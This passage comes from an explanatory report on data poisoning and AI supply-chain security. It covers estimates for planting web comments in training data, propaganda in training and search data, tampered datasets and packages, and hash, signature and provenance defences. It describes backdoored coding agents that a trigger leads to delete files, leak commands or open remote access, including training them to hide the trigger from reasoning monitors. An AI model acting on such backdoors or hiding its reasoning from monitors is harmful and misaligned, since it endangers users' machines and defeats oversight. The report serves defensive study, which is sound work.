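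The other defence is to delay inclusion. Wikipedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's wait would leave about 10% of it in the copy. Accepting corrections from anyone would let an attacker use the waiting period to remove good text.

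Attackers could respond by choosing quiet articles or languages with few moderators, or by using several accounts to restore an edit each time it is reverted. A delay does not help against changes that look correct to a human reader. The team told Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, about the attack and the defences. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the 2024 revision of the paper does not report a fix.

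Neither defence would help Common Crawl much. A delay helps only if somebody checks the pages in the meantime, and nobody moderates the web as a whole. The owner of a malicious website can also leave the text up until it is crawled.

### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could reach ordinary pages that belong to other people. Their attacker uses software to post comments, has no inside knowledge of the training pipeline and can't tell which pages a developer will keep. The chance that one attempt puts a poisoned document into the dataset is a product of three probabilities:

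P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

To estimate the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot for signs of comment software and found it on 3.4%. For the other two, they replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with their own text, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed all the filters. The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the dataset needs roughly 186,000 attempts:

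| Step | Share that passes | Left from 186,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,500 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page counts as English | 40.4% | 530 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 186,000 attempts fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skips those pages has to post only about 6,300 comments, and even fewer if they choose pages in English.

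The filters removed pages mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. The team also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but this made no significant difference. The filters score whole documents, so a short comment has little effect on a long page's score.

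Several things could make the attack harder than estimated. The 3.4% includes pages that require an account. In a larger sample, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts from people without one. If the attacker can use only those, 250 documents take about 820,000 attempts, still within the 100,000 to a million that Graf and colleagues consider practical. The estimate also leaves out spam protection that is invisible in the stored page, and it assumes that the crawler returns after the attacker has posted. The team tested posting only on websites they had set up, to avoid harming real ones.

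The comparison with 250 documents also favors the attacker because it counts a short comment as equal to a much longer document. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the dataset, or about six million attempts. Shifting a preference between two brands may take far more. For that, Graf and colleagues tested nothing lower than 0.001% of the training tokens, which is three million comments in a dataset the size of FineWeb's first release. Getting that many in would take over two billion attempts, about as many as there are pages in a monthly crawl. Graf and colleagues did not test whether a fixed number of comments would be enough regardless of the dataset's size.

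Developers could make the attack harder by removing comments during text extraction, or by comparing successive crawls of a page and treating newly added comments with suspicion. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast anyone can post.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertising also lets strangers place text on other people's pages, but it proved useless for poisoning. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages and found no text advertisements. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty placeholders, which a browser normally fills by running JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript. When the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame whose text the page itself can't access. The little text that appeared in the page came from the advertising platforms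 or was stray code.

Comments may also have to survive rewriting, because some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues poisoned about 250 to 300 pages for each of four attacks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite them paragraph by paragraph. This removed almost all of the artificial-looking poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of pages and verbatim repetition of a question in 1.0%. In the attack that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, 70% of pages kept the harmful answer but only 6.7% kept the trigger, which the backdoor needs to work as planned. But plain claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of pages.

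Rewriting therefore seems to be a decent defence against backdoors with odd triggers but a poor one against propaganda, which consists of fluent sentences whose meaning a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve.

### Real campaigns and live web search

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of outsiders deliberately changing a deployed model by planting text in its training data. Reports of "poisoned" chatbots mostly concern planted web pages that the chatbot finds through search. Many assistants search the web while they answer and pass the pages they find to the model, so a planted page can distort an answer within days without changing the model's weights. The operator can stop this by blocking the site.

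The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and other sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the making of an open language model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) recounts that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic the group called "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) shows how easily training data gets confused with the data that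 chatbots retrieve. Its headline is about the first, but NewsGuard's statement in the article is about the second.

The 33% figure is open to doubt. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from April 2025, criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. The auditors put 13 questions to four chatbots in two countries, four times each. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, mostly with a caution. Nearly all the citations came from narrow questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. The auditors blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than successful grooming.

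That explanation does not clear the network, since a propagandist can invent a story for the very reason that no one else will have written about it. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested subjects of this kind in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 70%, and GDI also counted claims that are merely contested.

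A larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave to election questions during Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda sites accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise before the election, so the researchers attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources in each language. The answers were generally factual.

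Activists have visibly influenced live search at least once. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members invent stories for AI systems to pick up, and partly to the AI's muddled summary of several sources. The forum started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). The episode shows that a few joke posts can lead a search product to give a false answer, but not that any model learned the story in training.

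### Real campaigns and training data

Propaganda certainly reaches raw training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for articles from the English-language Pravda site. It found 37 in the November 2024 archive and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny number compared with the roughly two billion pages in each crawl, but well above 250.

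DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but the evidence for an effect on models is much weaker. The auditors gave the opening sentence of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weights model from Meta, and checked whether it continued with the original text. They couldn't test Pravda this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times in 2023. So Meta very probably trained the model on a copy of it, but the test doesn't show whether the model would assert the article's claims when a user asks about Ukraine.

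Two other operations had less success. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a website run by Doppelgänger, a long-standing Russian influence campaign, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. The archive also has many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, but without their text, because they load it with JavaScript. This kept the propaganda on those pages out of training data, just as it does with advertisements. Press releases on Glassbridge sites don't depend on JavaScript, however, and Llama reproduced one almost verbatim.

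In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that state-controlled text changes models through training. They compared CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for publication. Of the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so blocking those domains would miss most of the copied text.

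To test the effect, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on different sets of Chinese documents, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and a random sample of CulturaX also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. The experiment shows a causal effect, but in a small model with little Chinese in its original training data, and the articles were concentrated at the end of pretraining rather than scattered among trillions of other tokens.

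The evidence for commercial models is indirect. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media when given the first ten words, which suggests that their developers had trained them on such text. In blind comparisons, people judged GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues say that each finding has other possible explanations, but they think state media control best fits them all. They also believe that the influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese state wrote these articles for Chinese readers, and developers collected them along with other text.

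Languages with little text online are probably the most exposed. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data for Uyghur. The developers of TildeOpen filter Russian state propaganda out of their training data. They believe they were the first to do so, which suggests that most models have had no such protection.

Activists are also trying to get material into training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that began in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links that lead crawlers to code full of errors. Its organisers want to damage AI models in general, but they have not shown a measurable effect on any of them. General damage is harder to cause than a backdoor, because the clean data contains plenty of correct code.

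## Tampering with published files and code, and the checks that detect it

An attacker who can change a dataset's finished files bypasses the crawler and filters that text posted on the web has to get through. They choose exactly what goes in and how much, and users download the result from a source they already trust. Most documented cases involve models and software packages rather than datasets, but datasets are on the same hosting sites, under the same accounts, and people load them with the same software.

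### Stolen tokens and lookalike names

Programs that upload files to Hugging Face use an access token, which works like a password. Developers sometimes forget to remove their tokens from code before publishing it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens in 2023. Anyone who finds a token with write permission can replace a file in the owner's repositories and keep its name, so the next user downloads the new file without noticing. Some maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so one leaked token can put many models at risk.

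An insider may not need a stolen token. According to press reports from October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, fired an intern for interfering with a model's training.

The change to the files can be small. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, considered an attacker who can edit the labels in a set of about 9,600 traffic recordings used to train a model to recognise vehicles by sound. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, the trained model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up only 2.7% of the recordings, so a developer who watches overall accuracy can easily miss the change. The result is less striking than it looks, because the clean model was probably already poor at recognising trucks. If it had recognised most of them, overall accuracy should have fallen by about 2.5 points after the attack. The 48 recordings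 were also about a quarter of the trucks in the training data.

An attacker who can't get into the real account can open another one with a similar name. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports of Hugging Face uploads falsely presented as coming from reputable organisations or as famous models such as Llama. A user who downloads one of these files can't detect the deception by comparing it with the hash on the same page, because that hash matches the fake file.

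### Code that runs along with the data

Loading a dataset can also mean running somebody else's code. Hugging Face's datasets library, which is widely used to load data from the site, long supported loading scripts. These were small programs in a dataset's repository that fetched and arranged its files. The library ran them on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so anyone who could edit the repository could run code on the computer of everyone who loaded the dataset. Hugging Face later made users agree before a script would run, and in July 2025 it removed support for loading scripts in version 4.0 of the library. Users of old versions remain exposed.

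Model files are similarly vulnerable because those saved in Pickle, a common Python format, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first defence against such files, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that traditional antivirus software often misses malicious models.

Some models also come with their own code, which can be harmful even if the weights are not. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes code that searches a user's private data for passwords and similar secrets while the user fine-tunes the model on it. Anyone who knows the trigger can then extract these secrets from the finished model, even though the dataset is sound and stays on the user's machine.

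Finally, the software that loads and processes a dataset depends on many other packages, and an attacker can tamper with any of them. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular framework for training models. People who installed PyTorch's test version in the following days got the fake component. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported a similar case in November 2026. Whenever Python started, two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole users' credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for GitHub Actions, a service that many projects use to publish releases automatically. An attacker with such credentials may be able to publish malicious versions of other people's software and data.

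In June 2026, a worm called Miasma got into dozens of Microsoft's GitHub repositories. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, the worm left its code in the repositories, where AI coding tools ran it without a developer having to install a poisoned package. Microsoft restored the repositories after a review and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the altered content.

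### Backdoored coding agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft blog post of 12 November, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and Northeastern University that measures how well such an attack works. In the study, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weights model on poisoned data and publishes the result as a useful coding model.

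The team trained two Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The training data were records of a much larger Qwen model solving about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents. In the poisoned records, the agent read a file or other text containing the trigger and then issued a harmful command. Each poisoned record had a clean counterpart without the trigger, to keep the model from misbehaving when the trigger was absent.

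The harmful command did one of three things: it deleted the user's working files, leaked every command the user ran, or opened the machine to remote control. The team tested the agents on tasks like those in the training data and on five well-known GitHub projects into which they had inserted the trigger:

| Poisoned records | Share of all training records | Success on familiar tasks | Success on new projects |
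|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 17% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| About 1,200 | 25% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

The command-leaking attack never worked on the new projects with about 240 poisoned records or fewer. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed no more than 90 examples, so this result supports the idea that more elaborate behaviour needs more poisoned examples. An outsider would struggle to slip that many records into somebody else's fine-tuning data, but a person who replaces the whole file could do it easily. Syros and colleagues tested only an attacker who controls the whole process, not a victim who trains on a poisoned dataset with their own settings.

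The poisoned fine-tuning made both models worse at ordinary coding, which might have put users off, so the team then gave them a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, had fallen from 42.9% to 38.1%, and the clean training raised it to 40.9%. On a second test the model did better than the original, and the attack success rate rose slightly, to 96.2%. The larger model recovered less than the paper's summary suggests. Its SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there, and it comes close to the original only if the tasks on which it ran out of time are left out.

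One version of the backdoor worked only if the agent program offered a tool specific to Claude Code. With the tool, the success rate was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger. Without it, or in a different agent program, the rate was zero. Someone who tests such a model in the wrong program will therefore not detect the backdoor, even if they know the trigger.

The models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before they acted, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch this version of the attack. When Syros and colleagues trained the models not to mention the trigger, the attack's success on new projects dropped to 1% or less, but they expect that attackers could train a model to hide it. They recommend checking where a model came from, testing it in the agent program it will run in, isolating it from the rest of the computer and giving it only the tools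 it needs.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to give a capable agent model hidden malicious behaviour, and that frontier AI agents could spot the unusual weights. If the attacker has edited a copy of somebody else's model, a much simpler way to detect the change is to compare the file's hash with that of the original.

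### Four files and a hash tree

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into a number between 0 and 2²⁵⁶ − 1, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A dataset may have thousands of files, so publishers can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, to combine the files' hashes into a single number.

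Suppose a publisher releases a cookbook in four files: soups, fish, breads and desserts. Their hashes are 12, 45, 78 and 31, all below 97 to keep the arithmetic short. To combine two neighbouring hashes, we add 3 times the left one to 7 times the right one and take the remainder after dividing by 97.

1. Soups and fish give 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which leaves a remainder of 60.
2. Breads and desserts give 3 × 78 + 7 × 31 = 451, which leaves 63.
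3. These two results give 3 × 60 + 7 × 63 = 621, which leaves 39.

The last number, 39, is called the root and stands for the whole dataset. Now somebody adds cinnamon to the fish recipes, and the hash of that file changes from 45 to 46:

| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Soups | 12 | 12 |
| Fish | 45 | **46** |
| Breads | 78 | 78 |
| Desserts | 31 | 31 |
| Soups and fish | 60 | **67** |
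| Breads and desserts | 63 | 63 |
| Root | 39 | **60** |

A user who knows that the root should be 39 can tell that something has changed and use the tree to find where. The hash for breads and desserts is still 63, so the change must be in the other half. One more comparison identifies the fish file as the one that changed.

The tree also lets a user check one file without downloading the others. Someone who wants only the fish recipes needs the soup hash (12) and the hash for the other half (63). They compute 45 from their own file, combine it with 12 to get 60, and combine that with 63 to get 39. For a dataset of a million files, this takes 20 extra hashes. (With only 97 possible values, a forger would find a fake file with the right hash after about a hundred tries. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.)

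The starting hashes have to cover everything that matters for training. In Dahme's version, each one covers a recording's name and label as well as its sound files, so changing a label from "truck" to "car" changes the root. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result doesn't match the expected value.

### Signatures and pinned versions

A hash is no help against someone who can change the hash as well. If the publisher lists the root on the dataset's page, a thief with the publisher's token can upload the altered fish file and change the 39 to a 60. The user needs to have saved the correct number earlier or to get it from somewhere the thief can't reach. A digital signature solves this in four steps:

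1. The publisher creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and announces the public one.
2. The publisher computes the root, 39, and uses the private key to produce a signature for it.
3. The user downloads the files and the signature, and computes the root again.
4. The user's software checks the signature against that root and the public key. It accepts the signature only if the matching private key produced it for exactly this root.

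If the fish file has changed, the user computes a checksum of 60, which doesn't match the signature for 39. The attacker can't sign 60 without the publisher's private key. This check works only if the publisher stores that key outside the account the attacker broke into, and if the user has the publisher's real public key.

Users can protect themselves against silent replacement of files by pinning, which means requesting one fixed version of a dataset. Normally a program requests a dataset by name and gets the newest version. Hugging Face keeps its repositories in Git, which identifies each saved version by a hash that depends on its contents. A user who requests a dataset by the hash of the original version will keep getting the original files, because an altered file belongs to a version with a different hash. If an attacker deletes the original version, the download fails and the user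 will notice. To guard against tampering by the hosting site itself, the user also has to recompute the hashes after downloading.

Pinning a dataset to one version blocks useful changes too. Someone who pinned FineWeb before January 2025 would have missed that month's additions and kept the websites that Hugging Face removed.

A pin covers only what the repository contains. For an index dataset, users also need a hash for every image to protect against split-view poisoning. For Ai2's Dolma 3 Pool, they would also have to pin the four linked repositories. Users also need to pin the packages that load the data, or their package manager will automatically install the next malicious update.

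### False alarms and signed malware

Hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized or re-encoded image. A strict check of LAION-400M would reject images on every one of the more than four million domains where Carlini and colleagues found changes. The user then has to accept a smaller dataset or turn the check off, which is probably one reason the check was optional in the download tool. A looser check could compare how the images look rather than their exact bytes, but an attacker could then search for a harmful image that still passes.

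A valid signature shows that someone with the right key or account signed a file, but not that the file is safe. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, describes how the Miasma worm began on 1 June 2026 with 32 packages in a collection of Red Hat software. The attackers hijacked the credentials that the project's automated system used for publishing and released more than 90 malicious versions. All of them had valid signatures meant to certify where a package came from and how it was built, so checking the signatures would not have revealed the attack.

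Hashes don't detect malicious content that was in a file from the start. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of shared registries of "skills", add-ons that some agents install automatically. One malicious skill can reach every agent that uses the registry, and checking its hash won't reveal what it makes an agent do. Hashes and signatures also wouldn't reveal the backdoors in the models that Syros and colleagues trained, because users would receive exactly the files that the publisher signed and meant to release.

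### Public logs and who uses them

A public log makes the misuse of a signature easier to discover. The idea comes from web security, where browsers rely on certificate authorities, companies that vouch for the identity of websites. After somebody hacked one of these companies, DigiNotar, in 2011, engineers created Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that the companies issue. Anyone can add to a log, but nobody can delete or change an entry without others noticing. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested, although the logs don't prevent false certificates.

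Sigstore applies the same approach to software, and Meiklejohn and colleagues have adapted it for models. The publisher's computer creates a key pair for a single use. The publisher then logs in to an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the new key to that account. After signing, the software adds a record of the signature to a public log. Publishers don't have to guard a private key for years, a burden that has put many people off signing. But anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner.

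The log lets users check that they have the same version as everyone else, so a hosting site can't send one victim a different file undetected. It also lets publishers look for releases they didn't make. In a case like Miasma, where the signatures are valid, an unexpected release in the log may be the only warning, and somebody has to be watching the log to notice it.

Few publishers sign their uploads. Hugging Face lets them sign with keys they manage themselves, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found signatures on fewer than 2% of models. Few developers used PyPI's optional signatures either, users couldn't verify many of those that existed, and PyPI dropped the feature in 2023. Maven Central, the main repository for Java packages, requires a signature for every package. Adoption therefore seems to depend less on the cryptography than on whether the hosting site requires signing or does it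 automatically. Meiklejohn and colleagues have released their signing tool as open source and were working in 2025 to build it into hosting sites for models.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for datasets. The best evidence is from the image collections that Carlini and colleagues studied. Six of ten maintainers added hashes after a direct warning, but three datasets released later had none. Signing a dataset would take little extra work, since a hash tree reduces even trillions of tokens to one short number.

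CSET recommends that the US government identify the most critical datasets, models and tools, have their security evaluated, and offer them from a trusted source. Unlike a signature, this would involve a judgement about the contents. But somebody would have to examine the data, and users everywhere would depend on that one source.

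## Records of where the data came from

A valid hash or signature shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody signed or published it. To learn what happened to the data before that, a user needs a provenance record. FineWeb's record for a web page can be short because programs copied and filtered the page. Many fine-tuning datasets have a more complicated history, in which people combine several sources, have a model write part of the text, and merge and relabel the result.

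### What a useful record holds

Suppose a small team wants to fine-tune a cooking assistant. The team takes 5,000 questions from a public cookery forum and has an open-weights model write the answers. A good record for one of these examples might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the question | Address of the forum thread, the poster's username, and a stored copy of the page |
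| Time of collection | 14 March 2026, 09:12 UTC |
| Licence | The forum's licence for posts, and the terms of use of the model that wrote the answer |
| Changes to the question | Greeting and signature removed, with the exact version of the script that did it |
| Source of the answer | Name and exact release of the model, the prompt, the settings and the date |
| Filtering | Score of 4 out of 5 from a second model, also with its release |
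| Hashes | One for the text before each step and one for the text after it |
| Responsible people | The person who collected the data and the person who approved its release |

Most of these entries are the same for all 5,000 examples, so the team can store them once and keep only the thread addresses, times, scores and hashes for each example. If the cleaning script had a bug for a week, or someone finds a backdoor in the model that wrote the answers, the team can use the recorded versions to look up which examples to discard.

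*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers also log decisions, including who approved a large training run and who allowed an exception for a particular data source. An investigator would probably start with the exceptions, since those sources may not have gone through the usual checks.

### Where the chain breaks

Dataset builders often lose track of where each item came from when they collect the data. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a dataset that indexes 12.8 billion captioned images. Its builders extracted each image's address and caption from Common Crawl, but not the address of the page that displayed the image. Many of the images are on servers that deliver files for other websites, so an image's address may reveal little about who posted it. A team collecting cooking questions from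 a forum would make a similar mistake if it kept the questions and the forum's name but discarded the thread addresses.

When a dataset contains model-written answers, its description may not identify the exact model that wrote them. It may mention only "ChatGPT", a name that OpenAI has used for a series of different models. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed public datasets and found that 15.0% of the synthetic ones named ChatGPT without a version. This matters for security because a model can pass unwanted traits on to another model trained on its answers. Even an exact name may stop being useful if the model is withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca's answers, in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer regenerate the answers or test the model.

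The record can also disappear when somebody reuses the data. Another developer might merge the 5,000 cooking examples into a collection of two million and credit them as "forum questions with synthetic answers". In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), a group of volunteer researchers and legal experts, traced the history of popular datasets. They found that big collections usually cite the papers behind their component datasets but don't list the original sources, which often become unknown after several rounds of repackaging. The volunteers had to go through about 500 papers by hand to recover the sources. For 7.0% of the datasets, they found only that text came from web pages the creators hadn't identified.

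Finally, the model's publisher may not say which datasets it used. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list any training datasets in their metadata. Someone who downloads the finished cooking assistant may therefore never find the team's record, however good it is.

### Formats and who vouches for them

Several formats exist for such records. They differ in how much they record and in whether anyone signs it:

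| Format | What it records | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing and upkeep | The creator, without a signature |
| Croissant 1.1 | Licence, creator, date and files; optionally hashes, sources and processing steps | Whoever fills in the metadata |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | The components of a product, with their licences and origins | The supplier who issues the list |
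| C2PA manifest | Hashes of files and the "ingredients" that went into them | The holder of the signing key |
| VAMP manifest | Hashes, location, copyright and links to source objects | The holder of the signing key, with a public ledger as evidence |

Datasheets are written for people to read, and reading them becomes impractical when a developer combines hundreds of datasets. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that generates "data provenance cards". The cards list sources, creators and licences in a structured form that a program can search, and developers can join the cards when they merge datasets.

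Croissant serves a similar purpose and is much more widely used. Its publisher is MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium. Version 1.1, from January 2026, can describe how somebody derived each dataset, file or single record from its sources, and which people or software were responsible. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but far fewer probably have a useful history. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), the creator must supply basic facts such as a name, description, licence, publication date and list of files. Hashes are optional, though strongly recommended for datasets with versions. A hosting site can also generate the metadata from a dataset's existing description, in which case any gaps carry over. The cooking team could fit its whole record into this format, but a valid Croissant file can contain almost none of it. (One example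 in the specification has a field for SHA-256 hashes with values half the proper length. They are probably just placeholders, but a program that checked them would reject both files.)

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Their developers have been extending them to cover datasets and models. If someone discovers that a dataset has been poisoned, a company can search its lists for every product that depends on it. But the lists may be poorly protected against tampering. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker who changes a component can also change its hash in the list.

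The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), best known for signed labels on photos and videos, has guidance for using the same kind of label, called a manifest, for AI. The manifest for the fine-tuned cooking assistant would list two ingredients, the original model and the 5,000 examples, each with an address and a hash. The examples could have their own manifest, stored in a separate file because a plain text dataset has no place for one. A developer can also include an attestation, which here means evidence about the software and hardware that produced the model.

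The guidance cites an earlier Microsoft design called VAMP, which Stokes, England and Kane presented in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* in 2021. It works in four steps:

1. The dataset's creator computes hashes of the data and labels, puts them in a manifest and signs it. A certificate authority vouches for the creator's identity.
2. The creator uploads the manifest to a database. A public ledger stores the manifest or its hash and preserves the order in which entries arrived.
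3. Before training, the model's developer checks the signatures and hashes of the data and the training software. For large datasets, the training program can check each batch as it loads.
4. After training, the developer signs a manifest for the model, with links to the manifests of everything that went into it.

A user can then follow the links from a model back to its datasets, or from a fine-tuned model back to the original one. But the main fields in the manifest don't include the time or method of collection, or the name of any model that wrote the text. Like any system based on signatures, VAMP protects only against changes made after signing, though Stokes and colleagues describe it as a way to prevent poisoning.

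No format in the table guarantees both a detailed history and a signature, but developers can combine the two. The cooking team could write its dataset's history in Croissant and then sign the file. The signature would make it harder for the team to deny later that it had made a false statement, but it wouldn't show whether the history is accurate.

### What audits of published datasets found

Most large audits of dataset records have looked at licences, because their authors were mainly worried about copyright. The Data Provenance Initiative's first audit covered 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. For each one, annotators searched for the licence that the creators had given to the data itself. They then compared it with what three websites displayed:

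| Website | No licence shown | Correct category of use | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The columns overlap because the last one also counts restricted datasets for which a website showed no licence. A stricter comparison uses only the 432 datasets that the annotators classed as restricted to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face showed 122 of these (28%) as open to commercial use and showed no licence for another 217. Contributors had often mistaken the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data. Even after tracing the originals, Mahari and colleagues found no licence for 31% of the 1,858 datasets. They counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence, but acknowledge that this is disputable.

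The follow-up by Longpre and colleagues compared the licences of 3,916 text, speech and video datasets with the terms of their sources. Datasets with a permissive or missing licence but restricted sources accounted for 79% of text tokens, 55% of speech hours and 65% of video hours. For text, the restriction often came from the terms of a commercial model used to generate part of the data.

Two audits from 2026 suggest that records are still poor. One of them, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences. These licences allow almost any use as long as people pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both the text and the notice. By comparison, 74.2% of the GitHub applications checked had both.

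*Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time, but "share-alike" terms, which require anything derived from the work to keep the same licence, did so only 4.7% of the time. Losing a licence along the chain is not necessarily a breach, because lawyers disagree about whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

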